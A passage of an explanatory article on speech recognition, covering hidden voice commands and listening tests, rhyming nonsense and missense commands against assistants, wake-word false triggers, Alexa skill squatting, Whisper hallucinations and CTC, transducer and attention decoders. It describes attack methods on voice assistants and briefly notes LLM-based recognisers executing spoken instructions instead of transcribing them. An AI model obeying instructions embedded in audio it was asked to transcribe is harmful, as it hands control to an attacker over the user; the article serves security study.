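The sums are harder to solve from a fragment, but a listener who catches only "minus" could still gain a little by choosing the smaller answer. Lepori and Firestone checked the questions where this kind of guess would be wrong, and people scored 67.8 percent on them, slightly better than overall. That rules out the simplest guessing strategy. But by the coin-toss model, people knew the answer to only about a third of these questions, so the result doesn't show that they usually understood the whole sum. The listeners also knew that every clip would contain digits and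 either "plus" or "minus", which left 110 possible sums.

Lepori and Firestone argue that their clips must fool Sphinx because they were built from Sphinx's own parameters. But the dropped words in the 2016 attempts show that a sound built this way can still fail. If some of the new clips would have failed, an attacker would have had to lengthen their phonemes, which should make them easier for people to understand. The researchers also repeated the first experiment with five of the original 2016 clips, and people scored 68.9 percent. So the basic result doesn't depend on the new clips, although nobody repeated the word and arithmetic tests with the old ones.

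### Knowing the phrase in advance

Distorted speech tends to sound clearer to people who already know the words. The effect is strong enough that Abdullah and colleagues withhold the text of the commands on their demonstration page, warning that the audio becomes "immediately understandable once the text is known". A captioned demonstration therefore makes a hidden command seem easier to understand than it would be for a victim.

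Sohoglu and colleagues found that written words made degraded speech clearest when they appeared before the sound, and that the benefit declined once the text came more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began. A phone that displays a command after receiving it would therefore do little to make the sound clearer, though the text on the screen might reveal the attack.

This effect could have spoiled Lepori and Firestone's third experiment. Someone who saw "medicine" among the options might think of "laughter is the best medicine", play the clip again and hear it that way. The fourth experiment was designed to prevent this. People who played the clip only once, before they saw either word, still scored 69.8 percent, so knowing the words in advance can't account for the result, although people did know that the phrases would be familiar.

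### Noticing a command and extracting its words

The two sets of results are compatible, because the researchers asked different questions. Carlini and colleagues showed that people who hear one of these sounds almost never write down the command, even if they are paid to try. Lepori and Firestone showed that some of the message survives, and that many people can use it when they know to listen for English and have two answers to choose from. In their introduction, Carlini and colleagues claim that humans cannot understand the sounds "at all", which is too strong.

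The transcription results are probably still closer to what a phone's owner would experience. The owner gets no warning, has no list of answers, and hears the sound only once, for about a second, perhaps with a television on. But the owner doesn't need to decode the sound to become suspicious. A burst of noise followed by the click of the camera might be enough. Neither study measured that, and the listeners in both had agreed to pay attention to strange sounds.

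A better test than transcription alone would play the sound to people who are busy with something else and ask afterwards what they noticed. It could then ask whether the sound was speech, with reversed clips for comparison, and only then offer possible commands. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), which studies commands hidden in other audio, includes a listening test that follows part of this procedure. People first classified each sound as normal, noisy or containing background speech. Those who chose background speech wrote down what they had heard, then listened again. About 15 percent chose background speech, but people recognised only 3.7 percent of the commands after the second hearing. With headphones that rose to 22.6 percent, so a test also needs to use the equipment through which a victim would hear the sound.

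### From Sphinx to current recognisers

Carlini and colleagues built the 2016 sounds to fit the bell curves of one recogniser, and they report results for these sounds only on that recogniser. They left neural networks to future work. The method doesn't carry over directly to an end-to-end network, which has no three-state phonemes to pass through in four frames. It also requires knowledge of a model's internals, so it couldn't be used against Siri and Alexa, whose models are not public.

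Later retests provide little evidence about this attack. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* retested commands from the 2016 paper in 2023, but it used the ones made by distorting recordings. Cloud transcription services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft recognised 9 or 10 out of 10 when given them as audio files. Voice assistants recognised at most two out of 10 played over the air. None of the services or assistants accepted a distorted wake phrase.

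The more general idea, that a machine's internal model can accept sounds people hear as noise, has held up better. In the earlier tests by Feather and colleagues, listeners did badly on sounds matched to a late stage of a neural network, even though they could choose the word from a list of 793. Choosing from a list is easier than free transcription, so the gap between the listeners and the network doesn't come only from asking people to write down whatever they hear. But choosing from 793 words is still much harder than choosing between two, and a two-choice test might reveal some understanding of these sounds too.

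Attackers also no longer need access to a recogniser's internals to make commands that are hard for people to understand. *ALIF* (2024) describes an attack on black-box speech platforms in which volunteers transcribed the sounds with a word error rate of 80 percent. By 2016 standards, those commands were fairly well hidden. But Lepori and Firestone's listeners did far worse at transcription and could still answer questions about what they had heard, so some of the *ALIF* volunteers may have understood more than they wrote.

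## The dictionary and the language model: nonsense heard as commands

"Voo terg spron" consists of ordinary English sounds but means nothing. When Bispham and colleagues at Oxford said it to Google Assistant three times, the assistant transcribed it as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". The researchers were testing whether the assistant could detect made-up words, and these transcriptions suggested that it couldn't.

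The mistake occurs when the recogniser uses its dictionary and language model to turn phonemes into words. Nobody has distorted the sound, and a person would hear these phonemes clearly enough to repeat them.

### Why nonsense comes out as words

A classical decoder can output only words from its dictionary. "Voo" isn't one of them, so the search ends at a nearby word with the same vowel, such as "who" or "blue". A person can instead decide that the sound isn't a word. Bispham and colleagues got the idea for their experiment from the made-up words that primary schools use to teach reading.

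A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a real word that sounds close to a given syllable. Assistants need very large dictionaries so that people can dictate notes and search the web, even though few of the words relate to commands.

The language model can then make things worse, because one misheard command word makes the next easier to mishear. Once the recogniser has mistaken made-up syllables for "turn on the", the language model can turn the next syllable into "light", just as it chose "light" over the better-fitting "right" in the earlier example.

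### The rhyming experiment

Bispham and colleagues chose five commands: "what's my name", "turn on light", "turn off light", "turn light red" and "turn light blue". Their software changed the consonants at the start of each word to make rhymes, and discarded any rhyme that was a real English word. A speech synthesiser read out the rest. They did the same with the wake phrase "Hey Google", then sent the recordings to the assistant as files.

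They continued until they had 15 working nonsense versions of the wake phrase and three for each of five commands. This took about 200 attempts for the wake phrase and about 2,000 for the commands, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the nonsense commands worked. No nonsense version of a sixth command, "who am I", worked.

The researchers then combined every wake phrase with every command and played the 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Four worked. One turned on a light and three turned it red. These four did not work reliably when the team played them again, although the files worked reliably.

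Some of the drop may have come from a change of voice rather than from the room. For the over-the-air test, the team switched to a different speech synthesiser, the one behind Alexa's voice. All four successes used the same nonsense wake phrase. None of the 210 combinations with the other 14 wake phrases worked.

The transcription didn't have to be exact. The assistant transcribed one of the four as "switch on the light" and carried it out. In the file tests reported in Bispham's thesis, it even accepted "turn right to red" as an instruction to change the light's colour. The interpretation stage is flexible so that users don't have to memorise exact phrases, but this also means that more transcriptions will work for an attacker.

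For the listening test, the researchers recruited 20 native English speakers online. Each heard 12 of the successful clips and two ordinary greetings, and wrote down any meaning they noticed. After some data loss, the paper reports 17 valid sets of answers and the thesis 19. Everyone understood the greetings. Eight people found no meaning in any of the nonsense, others wrote phrases such as "hands off the yacht" and "smoking cause pain", and one person thought a clip was French.

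Three people wrote "turn on light" for one clip, which contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that no listener heard a command in the sounds that worked. Nobody recognised the wake phrase, but with only 17 listeners that is weak evidence. Even if 16 percent of people could recognise it, a group of that size would include none of them about one time in twenty. Asking people to write down whatever they hear also understates what they can make out, as Lepori and Firestone's experiments showed.

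### The same syllables, different words

Bispham ran a larger experiment for the thesis, starting with commands in which only one word was nonsense and building on those that worked. For five of the six commands, between 12 and 64 percent of the versions made entirely of nonsense succeeded when sent as files. The sixth, "Turn light red", had done best over the air in the first experiment, but none of its all-nonsense versions worked.

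Over the air, 4 of 35 altered commands worked. Bispham counts 4 out of 40, apparently including five unaltered ones. All four that worked contained at least one real word. None of the five made entirely of nonsense triggered the intended command, though one woke the assistant. Six people listened to each recording, and for two of the four that worked, none of the six could make out the full command.

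The assistant's running guesses give a rare view of the search. For one nonsense version of "turn light blue", the guesses went from "turn" and "current" to "turn light", then "turn light you", and finally "turn light blue". For another version that differed only in its first syllable, the guesses included "Sky", "turn the" and "School Guide", and the final guess was "screen side view".

Bispham made these clips by joining separate recordings of each syllable, so the last two syllables were the same sounds in both. The assistant transcribed them as "light blue" after one beginning and "side view" after the other. Bispham attributes this effect of context to the language model, but some of it could come from the acoustic model, since a neural one can also take neighbouring sounds into account.

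Bispham retested the nonsense phrases six months after the first experiment. Eight of the 15 wake phrases and eight of the 15 commands had stopped working, but 40 nonsense commands that had previously failed now succeeded, 24 of them heard as "who am I". The true number may be higher than 40, because the retest of old failures counted only exact transcriptions. Google had presumably updated its recogniser in the meantime. The update changed which nonsense worked but did not make the assistant better at rejecting nonsense in general.

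### The wake-word detector

A wake-word detector has to run all day on the device's own processor. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, and detection used about half of the processor's time.

The detector gives a stretch of sound a score from 0 to 1 and wakes the device if the score is above a threshold. On this Echo the threshold was normally 0.57, and 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call. A lower threshold detects the wake word more often, including when it is mumbled or distant, but also wakes the device for more sounds that only resemble it.

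Suppose a device hears 20,000 words a day, 20 of which are its wake word. At one threshold, it might miss one of those 20 and mistake 1 in 10,000 of the other words for the wake word, causing about two false alarms a day. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to one every five days but miss three wake words a day. Owners would probably find the stricter device more annoying. Dorothea Kolossa, one of the researchers, says in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *When speech assistants listen even though they shouldn't* that manufacturers deliberately make the devices forgiving, so they are more likely to wake once too often than not at all.

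A second check on a server reduces the harm from this leniency. Amazon introduced one in 2017, and Apple, Google and Microsoft also had one by the time of the study. When the device starts sending audio, a larger recogniser on the server checks for the wake word again. If the recogniser doesn't find it, the server signals the device to stop, usually within a second or two. The device then ignores whatever command came next, but it has already sent a short piece of conversation to the server.

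This works well only if the server makes different mistakes from the device. For many of the wake words in the study, about half of the sounds that fooled the device also fooled the server. When both were fooled, the device could upload ten seconds of speech or more. Microsoft's server, however, accepted only 8 of 197 sounds.

### Thirteen days of television, news and speech

To find these sounds, the Bochum team put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. Four were Amazon devices, each set to a different wake word. The others included devices from Google, Apple and Microsoft, three Chinese models and a German one. A light sensor on each speaker detected when its indicator lit up.

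The team played recordings in 24-hour blocks, twice each. They included *Game of Thrones*, *The Simpsons*, American news programmes and collections of recorded speech. The researchers replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and two people checked that nobody in the recording had said the wake word or a related word. The main English-language test used 13 blocks, and gave these results:

| Wake word | False triggers | Hours of audio per false trigger |
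|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 1.6 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 3.1 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3.9 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 4.7 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7.3 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 14 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 35 |

Typical confusions were "Montana" for "Cortana", "Peter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". On the Amazon and Google devices, about three quarters of the triggers worked in at least four of the ten replays, so most were repeatable. Some confusions depend on the language. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a phrase used in weather forecasts, can sound like "Amazon".

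Almost all the triggers were speech. The exceptions were a ringing phone that woke the "Amazon" device and a car horn in *The Simpsons* that woke Alexa. About six hours of environmental noise produced no triggers.

The researchers also looked for triggers systematically. They synthesised 50,000 English words in ten voices and played them to the devices. To predict which words would work, they measured the distance between a word and the wake word as

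*L* = (*s* × *S* + *d* × *D* + *i* × *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted phonemes, *N* is the total number of phonemes, and *s*, *d* and *i* are weights. With all the weights equal, 17 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the device. The best version also took into account which phonemes recognisers confuse most easily, and raised this to 32. That makes Bispham's rhymes look like a sensible choice, since each keeps most of the phonemes of the word it imitates.

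In total, the team reported more than 1,000 sequences that woke a device by accident. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), describes a published dataset of more than 350 verified triggers. The number may be lower because the checking was stricter or because some triggers had stopped working by then. The measurements date from 2019 and 2020, and the team warns on the project's website that its examples may fail on current devices because companies keep changing their models.

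Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. A longer phrase doesn't always have fewer false triggers, though. In the test with single synthesised words, "Echo" had fewer than "Hey Cortana", probably because fewer common words sound like it.

### Heard correctly, understood wrongly

An assistant can also transcribe every word correctly and still do the wrong thing. Bispham and colleagues call an utterance "missense" if people understand it as an unrelated remark but the assistant treats it as a command.

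Researchers built a dummy banking app for Alexa, modelled on a real one from Capital One, with functions to give a balance, list transactions and pay a bill. Each function had eight sample sentences to show Alexa what a customer might say. When asked how much ice cream the speaker had, the app read out the bank balance, because the question shared its structure with a sample question about money. The app also read out the balance in response to a question about electrical equipment, because the question contained the words "current" and "balance".

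Developers can set an Alexa app to reject requests that don't match any function well enough. Without this setting, the dummy app matched even the word "hedgehogs" to one of its functions. With the setting on, it rejected "hedgehogs" but still accepted six of the researchers' sentences. The researchers don't report how many sentences they tried, so the success rate can't be calculated. The test also left out the wake word and the phrase that opens the app, and a real banking app would have many more sample sentences.

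Bispham ran a harder test on an ordinary Echo Dot, using the commands for 21 of Alexa's "Easter eggs", joke answers that developers hide for users to find. Ten people wrote sentences that reused the words of these commands with a different meaning. Bispham read the sentences to the device and kept only the trials in which Alexa transcribed all the important words correctly. In those trials, 15 sentences triggered the Easter egg and 132 didn't.

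Reusing the right words mattered most. Of the 40 sentences that contained all the important words of the command and added no others, 10 worked, compared with only 5 of the other 107. Word order and sentence type made little difference. In an earlier trial, one sentence caused Alexa to add an item to the tester's shopping basket, but that sentence began with "buy", so the response was somewhat reasonable.

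Bispham argues that people wouldn't notice such commands because they automatically pick the meaning that fits the context and don't think of the others. This is plausible for a sentence overheard in conversation. But some of the successful sentences were rather odd, and these experiments didn't test whether listeners would find them suspicious.

### Skill squatting

Nonsense and missense attacks require the attacker to make a sound near the device, whereas skill squatting needs only the owner's ordinary speech. Amazon calls third-party Alexa apps "skills". Users open them by name, and since 2017 they have not had to add a skill to their account first. An attacker can therefore publish a skill whose name Alexa often confuses with that of a popular one.

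In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues tested which words Alexa confuses, using recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 single words. They sent each of the 11,460 recordings to Alexa 50 times, because the same file didn't always produce the same answer. Alexa was right 68.9 percent of the time. A single word gives a language model no context, so this figure is weak evidence of Alexa's accuracy on whole sentences.

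Most errors were scattered, but some were very regular. Alexa got 24 of the words wrong more than half the time, and for each, a single mistake made up more than half of the errors. Eight of these words were confused with homophones, as with "sail" and "sale". Ten others were confused with words that differed by a single phoneme, as with "luck" and "lock".

The researchers then checked whether Alexa would make the same mistakes with new speakers. They used half of the speakers to choose 27 pairs of names, created a skill for each name in a private developer environment, and tested the pairs on the other half. In 25 of the pairs, Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once, and in 18 it did so more than half the time. The attack never worked with "Boil" and "Boyle", for no clear reason. "Loud" failed as a target because Alexa took "louder" as an instruction to turn up the volume.

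Some errors were much more common among speakers from one region of the United States, or among speakers of one gender, so an attacker could target a particular group. An attacker also doesn't need recordings of every name. Kumar and colleagues used the phonemes that Alexa confused in the 188 words to predict errors for 12,869 other words, and were right for about 28 percent of them.

Alexa's public store already contained 381 pairs of skills with confusable names, including "Cat Facts" and "Cat Fax". A reviewer who wanted facts about the band Phish complained of getting facts about fish. Kumar and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name to deceive. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), a later defence, secured about 91 percent of the skills a user would need, but with a false acceptance rate of about 20 percent.

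### Words from silence

Newer recognisers can produce words when the audio contains no speech. Healy (2025), in *The Sound of Silence*, describes a bug report about OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribed complete silence as the Arabic for "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, users got a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF. The likely source is subtitles in the training data, where a credit often appears while nobody is speaking. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) similarly attributes invented text in general to training on poor or machine-made transcripts, from which models learn to connect sounds with the wrong words.

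Researchers call this hallucination, meaning fluent text unconnected to the sound. It's easy to measure on recordings without speech, because any output is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper large-v3, one of the model's larger versions, produced text for 40.3 percent of non-speech recordings. Much of that text was stock phrases, such as acknowledgements and subtitle credits.

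Invented text also appears in transcripts of real speech. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper had invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics" in a transcript, and that developers saw such errors mostly around pauses, background sounds and music. A study from that year found invented content in about 1 percent of segments. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* calculates that at this rate, an interview of 100 segments has a 37 percent chance of containing no invented content (0.99¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent.

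In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a simple classifier could tell speech from other sounds using values from the part of Whisper's network that writes the text, yet Whisper still transcribed both with confidence. A classical decoder has no way to represent "not a word", whereas Whisper has the information but hasn't learned to respond to it by writing nothing.

That should make the problem easier to fix. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reduced invented text by adjusting the components that contribute most to it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes a method that changes Whisper's internal values as it runs. The method reduced invented text on every non-speech dataset tested, but made Whisper somewhat less accurate on ordinary speech.

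### Do stronger language models help?

Invented text can be very rare when a recogniser hears ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested four recognisers built on large language models. They invented text in 0.014 percent of English recordings and in at most 0.4 percent of recordings that mixed languages, the hardest category. These tests used speech, so they don't measure how often the recognisers invent text from other sounds. The same paper warns that such a model can fall back on "linguistic shortcuts" when the sound has too little influence on the text.

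When the sound isn't speech, a stronger language model seems to make errors more fluent and therefore harder to spot. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two recognisers that produce text in simpler ways than Whisper, bypassing the last sound-processing stage in each. The output became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs judged was a fluent invention. This fits the idea that fluent invention requires a strong language model, although the paper didn't run the same test on Whisper.

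Newer recognisers aren't necessarily better at rejecting sounds that aren't speech. According to the GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models*, Google's original Chirp recogniser correctly ignored music in television news, while Chirp 2 often invented speech there. The two models may differ in many ways, so the language model isn't necessarily the cause.

Recognisers built on large language models can also fail in ways that older ones couldn't. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unwanted translation, endless repetition and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. This last failure matters most for assistants that pass audio directly to a language model.

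None of these studies repeated the experiment with rhyming nonsense, so how well it would work on a recogniser from 2026 is unknown. Text invented from silence, such as a subtitle credit, is of little use to an attacker, who needs one particular command. A stronger language model could make the nonsense attack harder in a general transcription system, because it has many more plausible sentences to choose from than "turn on the light". In an assistant that expects short commands, a stronger model would be more likely to transcribe unclear sounds as those commands, unless its developers have also trained it to return nothing.

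## Recognisers that write letters without a phoneme stage

Many current recognisers, unlike the classical ones, have no dictionary. They write letters or pieces of words, so their design allows them to spell out "voo terg spron". Engineers first replaced the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks, and later replaced the rest of the classical design.

### From bell curves to neural networks

A Gaussian mixture describes the frames that belong to one phoneme state, independently of the other states. From about 2010, developers increasingly used a neural network instead. The network is a long series of simple calculations with adjustable weights. It takes the features of a frame, usually with those of several frames on either side, and returns a probability for every state.

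These probabilities add up to 1, so when the training software adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct state, the others must fall. The network therefore learns what distinguishes the states.

The hidden Markov model, dictionary and language model stayed in place. The hidden Markov model requires a score for how well a frame fits a state, but the network calculates how probable the state is given the frame. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) shows how to convert one into the other with Bayes' rule, by dividing each probability by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives 0.3 to a state that accounts for 10 percent of all frames, and 0.1 to one that accounts for 1 percent. The scores are 0.3/0.1 = 3 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the rarer state fits the frame better.

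This hybrid design made fewer errors but was no simpler to build, because its developers still needed phoneme spellings for every word and usually an older recogniser to label the training frames with states.

### Training on recordings and transcripts alone

Training an end-to-end recogniser requires only recordings and their transcripts. Nobody has to write a pronunciation dictionary, which helps most with languages that don't have one. Meta's Omnilingual system covers more than 1,600 languages.

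Training an end-to-end network also has a single objective. The software adjusts all the weights together to make the correct transcript more probable. In the classical design, developers fit the acoustic model to sound, estimate the language model from text, and choose the balance between them by trial. Improving one part may not reduce the errors of the whole system.

In exchange, the network has to learn spelling, which is hard in English. "Light" has three phonemes and five letters, and no sound corresponds to the *g* or the *h*. The letters *ough* stand for different sounds in "though", "through" and "rough". "Four" and "for" sound the same, so the network has to choose the spelling from the surrounding words. Even a clear recording can have several correct transcripts. Hannun's example is "triple A", which could also be written "AAA".

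Many recognisers make this easier by writing word pieces, which are letter sequences that occur often in text. A common word such as "light" can be a single piece, so the recogniser doesn't have to work out its spelling. It writes a rare name as shorter pieces or single letters.

### One letter or blank per frame

A transcript doesn't show which part of the recording belongs to which letter. Graves and colleagues (2006) solved this problem in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, and their method, CTC, is still widely used.

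At each frame, a CTC network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol called the blank. A path chooses one symbol per frame. To turn a path into text, the software merges adjacent repeated letters and then drops the blanks. With an underscore for the blank, the path "hel_lo" becomes "hello", but the path "hello" becomes "helo" because no blank separates the two *l*s.

Suppose someone says "no" in a recording of three frames, and the network returns these probabilities:

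| Frame | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five paths produce "no":

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| nno | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| noo | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
| \_no | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| n_o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| no\_ | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.072 |
| Total | | 0.486 |

The probability of "no" is therefore 0.486. The other 22 paths produce other texts, of which "o" is the most probable at 0.207. If "no" is the correct transcript, the training software adjusts the weights to increase its probability. The increase can come from any of the five paths, so nobody has to mark where the *n* ends and the *o* begins.

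Listing every path works only for tiny examples. "Turn on the light" has 17 characters, counting spaces, and about 3 × 10²⁹ paths produce it across 100 frames of audio. Instead of listing them, the software combines partial paths that have reached the same point in the text. CTC training adds up the probabilities of these partial paths, whereas the similar Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best one.

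In the "no" example, the partial paths that can still produce "no" after two frames total 0.27 for those ending on *n*, 0.18 for those ending on a blank after the *n*, and 0.24 for those that have reached the *o*. All of them can finish with an *o*, which gives (0.27 + 0.18 + 0.24) × 0.6 = 0.414. Those already at the *o* can also finish with a blank, which adds 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The sum is again 0.486.

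After training, the quickest way to get a transcript is to take the most probable symbol at each frame. This usually works, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.4 for *a* and 0.6 for the blank. The most probable path is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36, so the recogniser would write nothing. But three paths produce "a", with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. More thorough software therefore searches for the most probable text instead of the most probable path.

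CTC's main weakness is that, once the network has processed the sound, the choice at one frame doesn't affect the choice at any other. For example, the spoken phrase "triple A" can be written as "AAA" or "triple A". If the transcript starts with "A", the next letter should be another "A", and if it starts with "t", the next should be "r". CTC can't represent this dependence, so it also gives some probability to mixtures of the two spellings.

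For the same reason, a CTC network learns only a weak language model. Developers often add a separate one, using nearly the same weighted formula as the classical design. Hannun points out that a company moving from transcribing chats between friends to customer support calls can then replace the language model and keep the network.

### Using the text so far

*CR-CTC* (2024) describes the transducer, a design from 2012, as an extension of CTC with two more networks. A prediction network processes the text written so far, and a joint network combines the prediction network's output with the sound at the current frame.

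Suppose a transducer has already written "turn on the". The joint network returns a probability for each possible next piece and for the blank. If the software picks "light", it adds that to the text and runs the joint network again on the same frame. If it picks the blank, it moves to the next frame. Because a transducer goes through the recording in order, it suits live transcription. A newer version, the token-and-duration transducer, also predicts how many frames to skip, which saves time.

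Whisper instead uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of mel features into lists of numbers that describe each part of the recording in context. The decoder then writes one word piece at a time, and a calculation called attention determines how much each part of the recording contributes to each piece. The word pieces aren't tied to individual frames, and the decoder continues until it produces an end-of-text symbol.

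Whisper large-v3 has 32 encoder layers, 32 decoder layers and about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, *AudioSAE*, 2026).

Nothing forces the attention to move forward through the recording, so the decoder can get stuck and repeat itself. *Beyond Transcription* gives the example of someone who says "hey" ten times and gets a transcript with hundreds of them. In the paper's experiments, intervening on just one of the 640 units that link the decoder to the sound suppressed 78 percent of the repetitions in a set of difficult recordings.

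### A language model inside the recogniser

An attention decoder calculates the probability of a transcript piece by piece:

P(text | sound) = P(*y*₁ | sound) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, sound) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, sound) × …

Each *y* is a word piece. Without "sound", this would be the formula for an ordinary language model. The same transcripts train the network to match sounds with text and to predict which pieces tend to follow each other. In a classical recogniser, developers can reduce the language model's influence by lowering its weight, α. Here the network uses the same weights for both tasks, so there is no single number to lower.

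*Beyond Transcription* tested how often this built-in knowledge overrides the sound. The researchers synthesised 700 spoken sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 cases (22 percent). Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a large language model, did so in 251 (36 percent). The researchers designed the sentences to cause this error, so both rates would be far lower for ordinary speech.

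They then ran Whisper again on the 153 errors, replacing the output of one component at a time with its output for white noise. This restored the spoken word in 136 of them. Replacing parts of the decoder worked in 126 cases, as one might expect if the language model is in the decoder. But replacing parts of the encoder worked in 130, so the encoder's description of the sound also reflects which words are likely. (This is not a practical fix, because the researchers tried many replacements and knew the right answer.)

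In another experiment, the researchers skipped the encoder's last layers and passed its unfinished output to the decoder. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". It had enough information to get the first few words right, then completed the sentence with fluent words that weren't in the recording. In the same test, Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings in three languages. The phrase probably comes from a collection of acted emotional speech in its training data.

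### Phonemes inside the networks

End-to-end networks have no phoneme stage, but they may still represent phonemes internally. Researchers test this with a probe, which is a small classifier. They freeze a trained network, record the numbers in one layer while it processes speech, and train the probe to predict the phoneme from those numbers. If the probe is accurate on new recordings, the layer contains information about phonemes.

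Much of this work uses wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two networks that learn from audio without transcripts. During training, the software hides stretches of the recording, and the network predicts something about them. Developers can later add an output layer and train the network to write text. Any phonemes found in the network before that step can't come from spelling or a dictionary.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained both networks from scratch and probed all 12 main layers at many points during training. They used the F1 score to measure how well a probe could distinguish 38 English phonemes. The score combines how many examples of each phoneme the probe finds with how often its answers are right, and a perfect score is 1.

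After 100 training steps, the best layer scored about 0.18 in both networks. After 650,000 steps, it scored 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.76 in HuBERT. A sufficiently powerful probe might learn to recognise phonemes by itself, but the same kind of probe did badly on the barely trained networks, so most of the improvement must come from the networks' training.

Probes could already locate the boundaries between phonemes with a score of at least 0.65 after 100 steps, and this rose to only 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.79 in wav2vec 2.0. A boundary is often an abrupt change in the sound, whereas a phoneme's identity depends on context. Probes identified phonemes best in the middle and upper layers, with peaks at layer 8 in wav2vec 2.0 and around layer 9 in HuBERT.

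Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, used a simpler probe and measured how accurately it identified phonemes. In HuBERT, accuracy rose from 46 percent just before the main layers to 87 percent in the last three. In wav2vec 2.0, it rose from 51 to 85 percent, then fell to 74 percent in the last two layers. Always guessing the most common phoneme would have scored about 12 percent.

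Huo and Dunbar also asked whether the networks represent words separately from their phonemes. In the best layers, a probe could use a single frame to identify the word being spoken from a list of 8,217, with more than 90 percent accuracy. They then estimated the average effect of each three-phoneme sequence on a layer's numbers and subtracted it.

Accuracy fell substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but in the best layers it stayed well above 50.3 percent, the score for guessing the most common word that contains each three-phoneme sequence. The subtraction may have left some phoneme information, since a probe could still identify single phonemes with almost 30 percent accuracy. Even so, the result suggests that these layers contain information about both whole words and their sounds, which a classical recogniser keeps in separate parts.

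Whisper's encoder seems to be arranged similarly. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) reviews studies of accented and disordered speech in which Whisper's middle layers were particularly informative about pronunciation. Information about meaning becomes clearer in the later layers. In *Beyond Transcription*, probes on the last encoder layer distinguished pairs of categories, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

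Networks can do similar jobs with different internal features. Aparin and colleagues used a method that splits the numbers in a layer into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. More than half of the features reappeared when they repeated the method from a different random start. But the features from HuBERT didn't match those from Whisper.

The probes show that the network's layers contain information about phonemes, but no layer has to choose a phoneme before the next layer can continue. The probes don't measure how much the network uses this information to write text. They were also trained and tested on ordinary speech, so the results don't show what the same layers would contain when the input is noise or a distorted command.

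### Accuracy at the end of 2026

The Open ASR Leaderboard compares recognisers on public recordings of audiobooks, meetings, talks and other speech. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe the project, and an updated version of their paper covers 86 systems as of March 2026. These are the results for the best open system of each type on short English recordings, with Whisper for comparison:

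| System | How it writes text | Word error rate | Seconds of audio per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Attention decoder | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Large language model | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | Attention decoder | 7.44% | 146 |

The systems that rely most on the text they have already produced are the most accurate, but the simpler ones are much faster. At these speeds, the transducer would transcribe an hour of speech in about a second and Whisper in about 25 seconds.

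In November 2025, Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) reported that recognisers with large language models as decoders had the lowest error rates in English. By March 2026, these recognisers held six of the top ten places, but Cohere's system, whose decoder is not a ready-made language model, was slightly ahead of them.

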